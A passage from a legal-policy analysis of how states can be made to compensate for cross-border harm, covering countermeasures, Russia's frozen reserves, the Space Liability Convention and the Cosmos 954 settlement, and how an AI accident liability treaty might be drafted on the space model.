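- The government must be right about the breach. If the agent turns out to have belonged to a criminal gang, the government has broken its own treaty without an excuse and owes compensation.
- It must first call on the other state to comply, announce the measure and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to protect its rights.
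- The measure must be in proportion to the injury. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had gone too far when it diverted most of the Danube's water after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project.
- The measure must be temporary, and the government must choose one that it can reverse as far as possible.
- The government may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the other state's embassy.

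Countermeasures are not available against a host state that took due care. The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles leave open whether states that were not injured themselves may take countermeasures. Estonia argued in 2019 that they may do so to support the victim of a cyber operation, and France rejected the idea the same year.

### Russia's frozen reserves

The most important test of these rules is the dispute over Russia's central bank reserves. Russia can veto any attempt to repeat the Iraqi scheme. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the reserves after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By September 2026 Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments, had €204 billion of Russian state assets, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*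 (2026).

Governments can defend freezing Russia's reserves as a countermeasure because a freeze can be reversed, but spending the money is much harder to defend on that basis. Countermeasures are also normally taken by the injured state, which is Ukraine, while most of the assets are in the EU. Some lawyers reply that immunity protects state property only from courts, not from a government's own order. Others say that Russia owes Ukraine far more than the reserves are worth, so taking them would merely collect a debt. Firestone (2026), in *Belgium's 'Golden Goose' Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, an opinion piece in The Moscow Times, argues that the only legal way to take Russia's money is to transfer it to pay down the reparations Russia owes. This would be more convincing if someone with authority had set the amount of those reparations.

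Western governments have so far mostly used the income from frozen Russian assets. Firestone argues that the cash that has built up because of sanctions does not belong to Russia. In 2024 the G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed to lend Ukraine €45 billion, to be repaid from the windfall profits at Euroclear. Fakti's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations* cites EU figures of around €8 billion in such profits so far.

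In December 2025 EU leaders considered a plan to fund Ukraine from the frozen Russian assets themselves. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, led the opposition to the plan, citing legal risk and financial stability. If Russia won a lawsuit over the assets, Belgium might have had to find a sum equal to about a third of its annual economic output. The leaders chose to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Ukraine has to repay the loan only if Russia pays reparations. The assets stay frozen until then, and the EU reserved the right to use them for repayment.

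Russia has retaliated in its own courts. On 15 May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the Russian central bank 18.2 trillion rubles, about $250 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Moscow Threatens ‘Painful Response’ If Europe Seizes Russian Assets* (2026). Euroclear lost two appeals and does not recognise the court's jurisdiction. The ruling has no force in the EU, but the central bank could try to seize Euroclear's assets in countries such as China, the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan. Euroclear has sued in Belgium to block enforcement.

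The question came back in 2026 because Ukraine needed more money. The Kyiv Independent reported that in August Sweden, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain called on the EU to reconsider using the assets. Campaigners have proposed moving them from Euroclear to a new European custodian, with a promise to reimburse anyone who suffers a loss. The campaign's leader, Hugo Dixon, had no concrete answer when the newspaper asked how the EU would fund the reimbursements.

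On 18 November the European Commission proposed another loan of up to €45 billion, again reserving the right to repay it from the frozen assets. EU leaders failed to agree on it at their meeting on 26 and 27 November and planned to return to it in mid-December. The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026) reports that 24 of the 27 governments supported the loan, but all 27 have to approve the guarantee behind it. Almost five years after the invasion, nobody had confiscated the reserves that the EU froze.

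### The claims commission for Ukraine

Ukraine's supporters have also started to set up a body like the one that handled claims against Iraq. A register has recorded damage since 2023. On 16 December 2025, 34 states and the EU signed a convention in The Hague to create an International Claims Commission for Ukraine, which will examine claims and decide how much compensation is due.

The convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine needs 25 ratifications. Ireland became the fifth state to ratify it on 15 May 2026, the same day as the EU (Dutch Treaty Database, *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*; Kyiv Post, *Ireland Joins First 5 Nations to Ratify Ukraine Claims Commission*).

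The claims commission will have no money to pay the awards. According to an EU statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission signs Convention to establish the International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, officials are still discussing legal ways to set up a compensation fund. Even all of Euroclear's Russian holdings would cover less than 40% of the $588 billion that the World Bank estimates Ukraine's recovery will cost. But awards from a recognised body would give Ukraine a definite sum to demand in peace talks and strengthen the argument that Russia's reserves could be used to pay a debt.

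A commission of this kind is easier to copy for AI than the Iraqi levy, because it needs no Security Council vote. After a serious accident, a group of states could create one to record damage while the evidence was fresh. They would still need another way to make the responsible state pay.

### Sanctions and negotiated payments

Many unfriendly acts break no obligation. A government may expel diplomats, end aid, refuse visas or stop buying another state's products, as long as no treaty forbids it. It does not have to prove that the other state did anything wrong, so these measures are useful when the evidence on attribution is incomplete, or when a host state took due care and harm still occurred. Governments often call both these acts and countermeasures "sanctions", but the difference matters if the case reaches a court.

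Sanctions have sometimes led states to pay. In 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. Libya agreed in 2003 to pay up to $10 million for each victim, about $2.7 billion in total, in stages that depended on the lifting of UN and then American sanctions. But Libya had no veto in the Security Council to block the UN sanctions, which were pushed through by three members that did: Britain, France and the United States.

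Powerful states usually pay through negotiated settlements, without admitting liability. The Soviet Union settled with Canada this way after a nuclear-powered satellite fell there in 1978. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said its officers had put the wrong building on the target list and its databases had not shown the embassy's new address. By the end of the year it had agreed to pay $4.5 million to the families and the injured and $28 million for the building. An AI targeting system working from an old map could cause the same kind of accident, and the government responsible would have the same reasons to settle quickly.

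The Marshall Islands, which has fewer than 50,000 people, did much worse. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, it provided a $150 million fund in full settlement of all claims. The agreement also created a tribunal, which later awarded more than $2 billion and ran out of money. American courts refused to reopen the settlement. A lump sum fixed before anyone knows the extent of the harm favours the state that pays it. The effects of an AI accident may also take years to appear.

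### What a small state could do to a leading AI power

Suppose that an American or Chinese military agent shuts down the hospitals of a country with three million people. Neither power has given the International Court of Justice general consent to jurisdiction, and either can veto any Security Council resolution. The country could take countermeasures, but the main danger is that they would hurt it more than their target. Suspending landing rights would do little harm to the United States or China, and the country might lose most of its tourists.

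Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state, tried to get round this problem after the World Trade Organization ruled against American restrictions on online gambling. Antigua asked for permission to suspend $3.4 billion a year in trade obligations, including its protection of American copyright. In 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. Copying American films would have cost Antigua little, but threatening to do so did not make the United States pay what Antigua asked.

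Copying the AI power's software in the same way would not work well for an injured state, because companies usually keep their best models on their own servers, and anyone can already download the open ones for free. World Trade Organization members have also agreed to bring their trade disputes to the organization, so suspending copyright over a military accident would be open to challenge.

A few smaller states control something that AI powers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and exporting those machines already requires a Dutch licence. Withholding licences would hurt American chip designers and cloud companies. But the Netherlands depends on the United States for its defence, and ASML depends on American suppliers, so the Dutch government would be very unlikely to threaten this over one hospital. Other small states could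 join a larger group. Since December 2023, an EU law has let members respond together when another country uses trade to coerce one of them, but it does not cover AI accidents.

If a private company caused the damage, the injured state should seek payment from the company first. The company has no immunity, and courts can seize its local bank accounts and the payments that local customers owe it. This works only if the company does enough business in the country, because a company with few customers there might leave instead of paying.

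If a military's own agent caused the harm, the small state's best chance is a negotiated payment without an admission of liability. The hospital's government should preserve the evidence, publish a costed claim and ask allies to raise it with the other state. A $10 million claim is trivial for the United States or China, and either might prefer paying it to months of bad publicity. Agreeing to pay billions would be much harder, particularly if other countries affected by the same agent were waiting to claim. A court judgment for billions would also be hard to collect, as Missouri's against China suggests.

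## How the Space Liability Convention makes states pay

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 removes several obstacles that defeat most claims against a state. A government can claim for damage on the ground without proving a breach or carelessness. It does not have to try the launching state's courts first, and it can ask for a commission to decide the claim. However, the launching state can refuse to pay what the commission awards. By November 2024, 100 states had ratified the treaty (Li, 2025, *Autonomizing Outer Space*).

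### How two rivals came to accept it

In 1960 fragments of an American rocket fell on Cuba and killed a cow. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) recounts that students marched to the US embassy in Havana with cattle and demanded compensation. In June 1962 the United States proposed a liability agreement to the UN's committee on outer space, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. The negotiations lasted almost ten years. Li notes that the Soviet Union used Hungary as an intermediary to avoid dealing directly with the United States. India hosted informal talks, and Austria drafted some of the details.

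The Soviet Union wanted to ban private companies from space, and the United States wanted to allow them. The two powers had already compromised in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which lets companies operate in space but requires a state to authorise and continually supervise them and bear international responsibility for what they do. Article VII makes launching states liable for the damage their objects cause.

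*Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi, 2008) explains that most lawyers read Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty as attributing every private space activity to the state. This is a large exception to the ordinary rules on attribution. Pedrazzi has argued for a weaker reading, which would let a state escape responsibility by showing that it supervised the company properly.

Article VII did not settle whether the state had any defences or how a victim should claim, so the 1972 Convention was still needed. Perry (2025) writes in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* that the negotiators worried mostly about pieces of objects launched by foreign states falling on their own territory. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same interest, since each launched rockets that could hit the other.

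The terms also limited what the two superpowers could lose. Liability for collisions in orbit, where they owned most of the satellites, depends on fault. A commission's award binds a state only if that state has agreed to be bound. Canada tried to change this in 1971, but a United Nations committee report records that it dropped its amendment after other states offered a compromise. Any state could declare that it would accept commission decisions as binding in relation to other states that had done the same. Austria made this declaration, which is reproduced in the UK government's list of parties, but neither superpower did.

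### What a claimant has to show

If a fuel tank from a foreign rocket fell on the Manchester hospital and destroyed a ward, the British government would present the claim under Article VIII of the Convention, because the hospital could not (United Nations, 2008).

The government first has to identify a launching state, and there may be several. If Brazil paid an American company to launch a satellite from New Zealand, Brazil would be a launching state because it procured the launch, and New Zealand because the launch took place on its territory. On the usual reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the United States would also be one, because the company's launch is attributable to it. The three would be jointly and severally liable, so the UK could demand the whole sum from any of them. If the United States paid all of a £90 million claim for the ward, it could then ask Brazil and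 New Zealand for their shares.

It is less clear whether the Convention covers launches from the high seas, because no state provides the territory. From 1999, a company called Sea Launch sent up rockets from a floating platform in the Pacific. Pedrazzi reports that some authors think the Convention does not cover such private launches. The prevailing view is that it does, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes the company's launch an act of its own state.

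Once the British government has identified a launching state, it has to prove only that the space object caused the damage. Liability for damage on the ground is absolute, so the launching state would have to pay even if a criminal gang hacked into the rocket and steered it at Manchester. It can reduce or avoid payment only by proving that the damage resulted from gross negligence, or from an intentional act, by the claimant state or the people it represents. For example, if the hospital's staff ignored a warning and sawed up the tank, the launching state might not have to pay for their injuries. A state whose space activity broke international law cannot use this defence.

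The Convention covers death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. It sets no limit on compensation, which must restore victims to the position they would have been in without the damage. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers indirect losses, such as the income the hospital loses while the ward is closed, or damage without physical impact. According to the Space Studies Institute, a US Senate committee understood Article VII of the 1967 treaty to cover only "physical, nonelectronic damage". Harm from a satellite that jammed the hospital's radio link might therefore fall outside the Convention.

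The Convention does not cover harm to the launching state's own nationals, to foreigners taking part in the operation, or to foreigners who are near a planned launch or recovery site by invitation.

For everyone else, the Convention is more generous than the ordinary rules on diplomatic protection. If the hospital belonged to a Luxembourg company and Luxembourg did not claim, the UK could do so, because the damage happened on its territory. A third state could claim for its permanent residents if neither Luxembourg nor the UK did. None of these states would have to wait for the victims to try the launching state's courts first. The victims may choose to sue there, but a state cannot claim under the Convention for the same damage while their case is under way.

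The government has one year to present its claim, counted from the damage or from the identification of the launching state. If it learns the facts later, the year runs from when it learned them or reasonably should have. It can file before it knows the full extent of the damage and revise the claim until a year after that extent is known. This rule would suit harm that takes years to appear, such as harm from a radioactive accident.

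If a year of negotiation brings no settlement, either side can ask for a claims commission. Each side appoints one member, and they choose a chairman together. If they have not agreed on one within four months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one within another two months. A state cannot block the process by refusing to appoint a member, because the chairman then decides the claim alone. The commission normally has a year to decide. Without extensions, the British government could have a decision about two and a half years after submitting its documents, allowing 12 months for negotiation, up to six to form the commission and 12 for the decision.

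The commission must publish its decision with reasons. The decision is binding only if both states agreed to that beforehand. Otherwise, it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. Pedrazzi thinks the liability rules are the Convention's strength and the procedure for settling claims is its main flaw.

### Cosmos 954

Li counted only one formal claim under the Convention by November 2024, which concerned the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954. The Soviet Union launched the military satellite, which had a nuclear reactor on board, in September 1977, and it soon malfunctioned. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill, but they fell in remote country and injured nobody.

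Canada's armed forces and its nuclear regulator searched for the debris until October, with American help. It was easy to prove whose satellite it was, because one fragment had Cyrillic lettering and a Soviet representative confirmed the origin of the debris at a UN meeting. Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the first anniversary of the crash.

The harder question was whether Canada had suffered damage as the Convention defines it, since no one was hurt and no building was hit. In its statement of claim, which appears on the Japanese space agency JAXA's page *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada argued that the debris had made part of its territory unfit for use and that this was damage to property. Canada also argued that the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty merely by entering the country's airspace.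 Schwartz and Berlin considered this argument extremely weak.

The UN General Assembly later supported Canada on clean-up costs. Its non-binding 1992 principles on nuclear power in space include properly documented spending on search, recovery and clean-up in compensation under the Convention.

Canada claimed only its extra costs, leaving out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. The International Court of Justice later similarly refused to compensate Costa Rica for the ordinary salaries of its officials. Canada also left out the American contribution, which Schwartz and Berlin put at about $3 million, and did not ask for interest. The Soviet Union paid about half the claim.

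| | Amount (C$) | Share of Canada's spending | Share of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada spent | 13,970,143.66 | 100% | – |
| Canada claimed | 6,041,174.70 | 43.2% | 100% |
| The Soviet Union paid | 3,000,000.00 | 21.5% | 49.7% |

Canada claimed 37% of its costs for the first three months and 85% of its later costs, probably because the early search relied heavily on troops and aircraft it already had. Canadian prices rose by roughly a third between the crash and the settlement, so in 1978 money Canada recovered about 16% of what it had spent.

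The two governments signed the settlement on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union did not admit liability. Canada accepted the money in "full and final settlement" of everything connected with the satellite, although its original claim had reserved the right to ask for more if it discovered further damage.

Neither government explained why they settled on half. The Soviet Union could have argued that there was no damage to property. It had also offered to send specialists to help with the clean-up, but Canada refused. Li points out that refusing help does not cancel a claim, since the Convention provides for assistance only when the injured state requests it. Schwartz and Berlin found no sign that intelligence work made up much of the bill, but they suggest that the Soviets may have suspected Canada of searching partly to study the satellite.

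Li credits the Convention with simplifying the negotiations, because the two sides never had to argue about whether the Soviet Union had been careless. The Convention may also have helped start them. The first of three negotiating sessions took place in February 1980, just after Canada gained the right to request a claims commission. The timing could be a coincidence, but a public ruling against the Soviet Union would have been embarrassing even if it was not binding. The sum was tiny for a superpower, so the case does not show whether a launching state would pay billions.

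### Passing the cost to launch companies

The Convention makes states pay, but companies now own most rockets, so governments use launch licences to recover some of the cost. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these licences, and Congress has set up three layers of cover for harm to the public.

1. The company buys insurance, which also protects the US government. The FAA sets the amount by estimating the largest loss that is reasonably likely, leaving out accidents to the public with a probability below one in ten million. The company never has to insure for more than $500 million against claims by the public.
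2. If claims exceed the insurance, the government covers up to $1.5 billion more in 1989 dollars, which is roughly $4 billion today. Congress must first vote the money, and the cover does not apply if the company caused the harm by wilful misconduct.
3. The company is responsible for anything above that.

Suppose the FAA requires $200 million of insurance and the rocket destroys a foreign port, causing $700 million of damage. The insurer pays $200 million and the government pays the remaining $500 million if Congress approves. If the damage were $6 billion, the insurer would pay $200 million, the government would pay $4 billion, and the company would owe $1.8 billion that it might not have. This only divides the cost within the United States, which would still owe the foreign state the full $6 billion under the Convention.

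This arrangement creates a version of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. The company pays nothing extra as damage rises from $200 million to $4.2 billion, so liability gives it little reason to prevent the more serious accidents. The FAA therefore regulates safety directly. It licenses a launch only if the expected number of public casualties is at most one per 10,000 launches. Congress has always given the government's layer an expiry date and has repeatedly extended the date.

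US rules also generally require the insurance for an orbital launch to last only about 30 days after the payload separates. If a rocket stage stays in orbit for a year and then falls on a house abroad, the United States could be liable without insurance to cover the damage.

Britain relies more on reimbursement. A company with a British licence must repay the government for claims brought against the state, usually up to about €60 million. France makes the operator pay up to a similar limit and guarantees the rest.

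### Debris cases since 2024

More launches have brought more debris. Several recent cases seem to have warranted claims, but no government has publicly presented one over any of them.

On 8 March 2024 a metal cylinder weighing about 0.7 kilograms tore through the roof and two floors of Alejandro Otero's house in Naples, Florida, while his son was at home. NASA confirmed that it came from a pallet of old batteries released from the International Space Station in 2021, which the agency had expected to burn up. The family asked NASA for more than $80,000. Because the Oteros were Americans and the United States had launched much of the station and discarded the pallet, they could not use the Convention to claim against their own government. Perry notes that such victims can rely only on national law. The family's lawyer pointed out that the United States would have been absolutely liable to a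 foreign family in the same position.

A Japanese spacecraft had carried the pallet into orbit, so Japan was arguably a launching state as well. On one reading, the United States could have claimed compensation from Japan on the family's behalf. But it would have been asking an ally to pay for damage caused by a pallet that NASA had discarded, and Japan could have asked the United States to repay the money.

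In April 2024, Barry Sawchuk, a farmer in Saskatchewan, Canada, found a 40-kilogram piece of a SpaceX Dragon spacecraft on his land. SpaceX staff collected it that June and paid him an undisclosed sum. Canada could have claimed compensation from the United States under the Convention, but the payment made a claim unnecessary.

When a metal ring about 2.5 metres across and weighing about 500 kilograms fell on the Kenyan village of Mukuku on 30 December 2024, Kenya could not be sure which state to claim against. The Kenya Space Agency said that the ring probably came from a rocket, but did not publicly name the launching state. It also said that press reports of Kenya demanding compensation from India were false. The Convention's one-year limit on claims need not have prevented a later claim, because it runs from when Kenya could reasonably have identified the launching state.

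On 19 February 2025, parts of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket landed in several places in western Poland, including the grounds of a warehouse near Poznań, where they damaged some lighting equipment. The Polish Space Agency identified the rocket the same day. A diplomatic claim would probably have cost more in officials' time than the damage was worth. The government instead dismissed the head of the agency, which had failed to pass on a warning properly.

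A SpaceX Starship rocket broke up on 16 January 2025 and dropped debris on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, where the FAA recorded one report of minor damage to a vehicle. Another broke up on 6 March and dropped debris near the Bahamas. The British and Bahamian governments focused more on future flights than on compensation. Britain asked the United States to reconsider the route of the next flight, and the Bahamas suspended landings of SpaceX rockets off its coast, which it had recently agreed to allow for a fee.

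Mexico came closest to legal action. In June 2025 a Starship exploded on a test stand in Texas, near the border. President Claudia Sheinbaum complained of contamination on the Mexican side and said her government was reviewing which international laws had been broken. A claim under the Convention would have been difficult. The treaty covers attempted launches, but the United States could argue that a ground test was not an attempted launch. Mexico would also have had to show that litter and pollution on its beaches counted as damage to property, as Canada had argued over Cosmos 954.

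These cases do not prove that the Convention has failed. Space debris has so far done very little harm to people on the ground, and small payments by a company are quicker than negotiations between states. But nobody has tested the Convention on a serious accident. A government that depends on SpaceX to launch its satellites may also be reluctant to complain about a citizen's damaged roof.

### When AI steers the satellite

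If an AI system steers a satellite into a house, the launching state is still absolutely liable. Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, explains that software is a component of the satellite, so the state has to pay whether a person or a program chose the course. Claims for damage in orbit are harder because the claimant must prove fault, which the Convention does not define.

Fault was hard to establish even without AI. In February 2009 Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian satellite, above Siberia, and neither government filed a claim. The United States could have argued that Russia should not have left a dead satellite in a busy orbit, and Russia that only the Iridium satellite could have moved out of the way. No binding traffic rule required either to act. Russia was also a launching state of both satellites, because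 it had launched Iridium 33 on one of its own rockets.

Chatzipanagiotis would base fault on a breach of agreed rules, a failure to give due regard to other states' interests, or unreasonable behaviour. Codes of conduct, technical standards and industry practice can show what is reasonable. For an AI system, a claimant could ask whether the operator used good training data, tested the system with the satellite's other parts, fixed known flaws, and left people a way to intervene.

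He also suggests that, at a minimum, the launching state is at fault if a reasonable person operating an ordinary satellite would most likely have avoided the crash. This test is useful where a person could have done the job, but it sets the standard too low for a system that is better than any human pilot, and it does not work for tasks that no human could perform.

The claimant must then prove that the fault caused the collision. Suppose an operator trains its avoidance system on data from a single tracking network, and the satellite avoids a piece of debris but hits another country's weather satellite. Relying on a single source looks careless, but the operator could say that nobody could have foreseen a manoeuvre the system worked out itself. Chatzipanagiotis thinks that such damage may often be too unforeseeable for liability. The operator's argument would be weaker if its tests had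 shown the satellite making similar manoeuvres, but only the operator has those tests, and the Convention gives the claims commission no power to demand them.

A dispute in 2021 shows how little a state may know about why another state's satellite moves as it does. China told the UN that its space station had twice moved to avoid satellites in SpaceX's Starlink network, which use automated collision avoidance. It said that one of them had been manoeuvring continuously and that its strategy was unknown. The United States replied that the risk of collision had not been high enough to require a warning. There was no collision, so neither government had to prove its case. If there had been one, China would have had to show fault in a manoeuvre without knowing the reason for it.

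Extending absolute liability to damage in orbit would spare claimants from proving fault. Chatzipanagiotis opposes this because, in his view, states operating satellites have accepted the same risks, unlike people on the ground. He prefers traffic rules and safety standards, even non-binding ones, with insurance to cover the remaining losses.

Li also wants specific standards of care for AI systems and a wider group of liable parties. At present, a state that only provided the launch site may have to pay for a decision made by a foreign company's software. It could recover money from the other launching states, but not from the software company's state unless that state also took part in the launch. Li would also reconsider absolute liability for damage on the ground, but victims there have the strongest case for keeping it, since they are even less able than another satellite operator to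 explain what the software did.

Wedenig (2025), in *The Liability of the Launching State Under the Outer Space Treaty*, argues that highly advanced AI could be a fundamental change of circumstances, which can entitle a state to suspend or leave a treaty. The International Court of Justice has never accepted a plea of fundamental change in a judgment, and it rejected Hungary's in the 1997 case over the Danube dams. A state that wants to leave the Liability Convention does not need this plea, because Article XXVII lets any party withdraw on one year's notice.

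## Drafting an AI liability treaty on the space model

A treaty making states liable for AI accidents could copy the Space Liability Convention and replace "space object" with "AI system". The draft would be short and generous to victims, but it would be hard to determine which state had launched the system. A satellite has a handful of launching states, while an AI model can pass through several countries and dozens of companies before it hurts anyone.

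Suppose a company in state A trains a large model and publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and change it. A start-up in state B modifies the model to control large batteries on electricity grids. A firm in state C runs the modified version on its own servers and sells the service abroad. No government orders or runs any of this. The system then discharges the batteries at the wrong moment and blacks out part of state D. D puts its loss at $200 million: $20 million for deaths and injuries, $30 million for burnt-out equipment and $150 million for interrupted business.

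### Which AI systems to cover

The narrowest option is to cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Few companies can afford training on that scale, so governments would know whom to license. Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, uses such a threshold in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which proposes a government insurance scheme. Trout would measure "effective compute", the number of calculations adjusted for how efficiently the algorithm uses them, and a government agency would estimate the adjustment. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on who makes that estimate, since it could decide whether a state owes money.

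A threshold would also miss the start-up in B, because modifying a model takes far less computing power than training one. The European Commission faced this problem under the EU's AI Act, and its 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the change used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

A drafter could instead list dangerous uses, such as running power grids or hospitals. That list would cover the start-up but not a general office agent that gets into a hospital's network, because nobody built the agent for hospital use.

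A treaty could instead define the accidents it covers, whatever system caused them. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The test might depend on the sum lost, the kind of technical failure, or whether the event hit critical infrastructure. D's blackout could qualify however small the model was. But states can't require licences or insurance in advance without knowing which companies might cause such an accident. A workable draft would probably base compensation on the type of accident and licensing on computing power.

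### Which state pays

The definition of the liable state matters more than any other clause. The table applies seven versions to the blackout.

| The treaty makes liable the state... | Who pays D | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| where the original developer is based | A | A's company cannot recall published weights |
| where the training ran | A, or another state if the company rented a data centre abroad | That state may have supplied only land and electricity |
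| where someone last modified the model | B | The work may take a few days and leave no public trace |
| whose company was running the model | C | The company may be small, and it can move |
| where the servers stood | C | Servers are easy to rent in another country |
| whose government ordered the system | Nobody | Purely private accidents go uncompensated |
| that fits any of these descriptions | A, B and C, each for the whole sum | A may pay for a change that it could not prevent |

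The two rows on running the model have the same answer only because the firm in C owns its servers. If the start-up in B had rented them and run the service itself, the state of the operator would be B, and C would be linked to the service by little more than the rented servers.

The case for holding A liable is that its company knows the most about the model and can test it before release. Trout makes this argument about companies, calling developers the "least-cost avoiders", those who can prevent the harm most cheaply. The case for holding C liable is that the firm there could have watched the batteries and switched the system off. B's start-up made the change that may have caused the blackout, but B's government is the least likely of the three to have heard of the project.

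The space model would make A, B and C each liable for the full $200 million. D could claim it all from the richest, which could then recover shares from the other two. When a collision in orbit harms a third state, the Space Liability Convention by default divides the compensation between the responsible states according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault. With an equal split, each would pay about $66.7 million. This version is best for victims because D could be paid without first working out what went wrong between the three companies.

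Governments would also consider their own industries when choosing which state should be liable. A country whose companies publish models for the whole world would favour holding the state where the model was running liable, while countries that mostly import AI would want the developer's state to be liable.

### Absolute, strict or fault-based liability

Absolute liability suited falling satellites because people on the ground had no part in the launch, could not protect themselves, and could not see the engineering records. A patient in D whose ventilator lost power is in the same position, since she did not choose the AI model and the test results are in A.

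Satellites, however, do damage in a simple way. When a fuel tank falls through a roof, the roof's condition doesn't matter. In D, half the transformers might have been past their service life, the grid operator might have ignored an alarm, and a criminal might have hijacked the agent. Absolute liability would make A pay even for the damage these other causes contributed.

Strict liability with a few listed defences would be fairer to A. The most useful defence would let the developer's state escape liability if it proved that someone else's modification had removed a working safeguard. But A would then have a reason to dispute every claim, using evidence that D could not easily check.

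If liability depended on fault, D would have to show what A's officials knew or should have known about the model. The International Law Commission tried to ease this burden for hazardous activities generally. Pemmaraju records that Julio Barbosa proposed in 1989 to hold a state accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the risky activity. He later reversed the burden, so that the state would be presumed to know unless the evidence showed otherwise. Developing countries were still not satisfied. An AI treaty could apply the presumption only to states that host developers above the computing threshold, since A could hardly claim to be unaware of its largest AI company.

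The Space Liability Convention requires states to prove fault when their satellites are damaged in orbit, a risk they accepted by putting them there. A drafter could divide AI victims in a similar way. People in D who had never dealt with the system would recover without proving fault. The grid operator, which bought the service and could have asked for tests, would have to prove fault to recover for its $30 million of equipment.

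### Which losses count

If a drafter copied the 1972 definition of damage, D could claim $50 million for deaths, injuries and equipment. The other $150 million would depend on whether a commission accepted lost business as indirect damage. The definition could also leave out much of the harm that software does, since a state might owe nothing for an agent that wiped a hospital's records or froze a country's payments without causing physical damage.

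The nuclear treaties offer a better definition of damage. Amendments in 1997 and 2004 extended them beyond injury and property to cover the cost of preventive measures, the cost of restoring a damaged environment, and some lost income. The equivalents for AI would be the cost of stopping the agent, rebuilding networks and restoring data, which can all be documented with invoices.

Pure economic loss is harder to cover because it spreads from one business to the next. A blackout closes a factory, its customers run short of parts, and their customers lose sales. Covering all of these losses would make the total impossible to predict, and governments would probably refuse to sign. A treaty could limit compensation to people and firms that lost power themselves, and set a fixed sum for each day. At $100 a day, a three-day blackout affecting 200,000 households would cost $60 million, and nobody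 would need to examine each household's accounts.

Some harms are probably beyond any such treaty, such as the cultural erosion and algorithmic bias that Tran mentions, which build up slowly and are difficult to trace to one actor. Claims for slow harm also need a longer deadline than the one year in the Space Liability Convention. Under the amended Paris Convention on nuclear liability, people have 30 years to claim for injury and ten for property damage. Radiation can take decades to cause a cancer, but most software accidents are apparent within days, so a ten-year limit for injuries in an AI treaty would cover nearly all of them.

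### Companies, insurance and a cap

The nuclear treaties place liability on the company that operates the plant, with government backing. They grew out of the United States' experience in the 1950s, when companies would not build reactors because no insurer would cover the worst accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which operators bought as much private insurance as they could get, which Tran puts at $50–65 million, and the government covered a further amount. European states adopted the Paris Convention in 1960, and the UN's nuclear agency sponsored the Vienna Convention in 1963.

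Both conventions make the operator liable without proof of fault, and normally make nobody else liable. If a supplier's faulty valve causes the accident, victims still claim from the operator. This rule, called channelling, gives victims one defendant and one country's courts, and lets insurers write one policy instead of dozens.

The amended Paris Convention and its supplement provide compensation in three layers. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the state where the plant stands adds up to €500 million, and the member states together add up to €300 million. The total of €1.5 billion would easily cover D's blackout, but a €5 billion disaster could leave victims €3.5 billion short. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, compensation payments passed ¥10 trillion, roughly 40 times the three layers combined. Japan was outside the Paris system and set no limit on the operator's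 liability, but the operator could pay only because the government financed it.

The conventions also had gaps. Tran notes that the Paris and Vienna systems were not linked until the late 1980s, so victims in a Vienna country could not rely on the Paris Convention after an accident in a Paris country. Tran also writes that the Paris Convention gives operators no exemption for armed conflict, but this appears to be a mistake. The 2004 amendments removed the exemption for exceptional natural disasters and kept the one for armed conflict.

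The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss follow the same pattern for all hazardous activities, but they are not binding and set no amounts. Under the principles, states should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to hold insurance. If the money runs out, the state where the activity takes place should make sure more is available. The principles define the operator as whoever was in command or control of the activity when the accident happened.

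In the blackout, that definition points to the firm in C. Trout would instead channel liability for critical accidents to the developer, the company in A. Each choice has a serious drawback. The firm in C may have ten employees and no money. Tran notes that a nuclear operator is a large business that can absorb risk, while many AI companies downstream of the developer are small, especially in poorer countries. But if the company in A had to pay for harm from every use of a model it could no longer control, it would probably stop publishing weights. Tran thinks that finding the right place to channel liability for AI is "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible". That is a fair description of open-weight models, but it is too pessimistic for services that a developer runs itself, where the developer is plainly the right party to hold liable.

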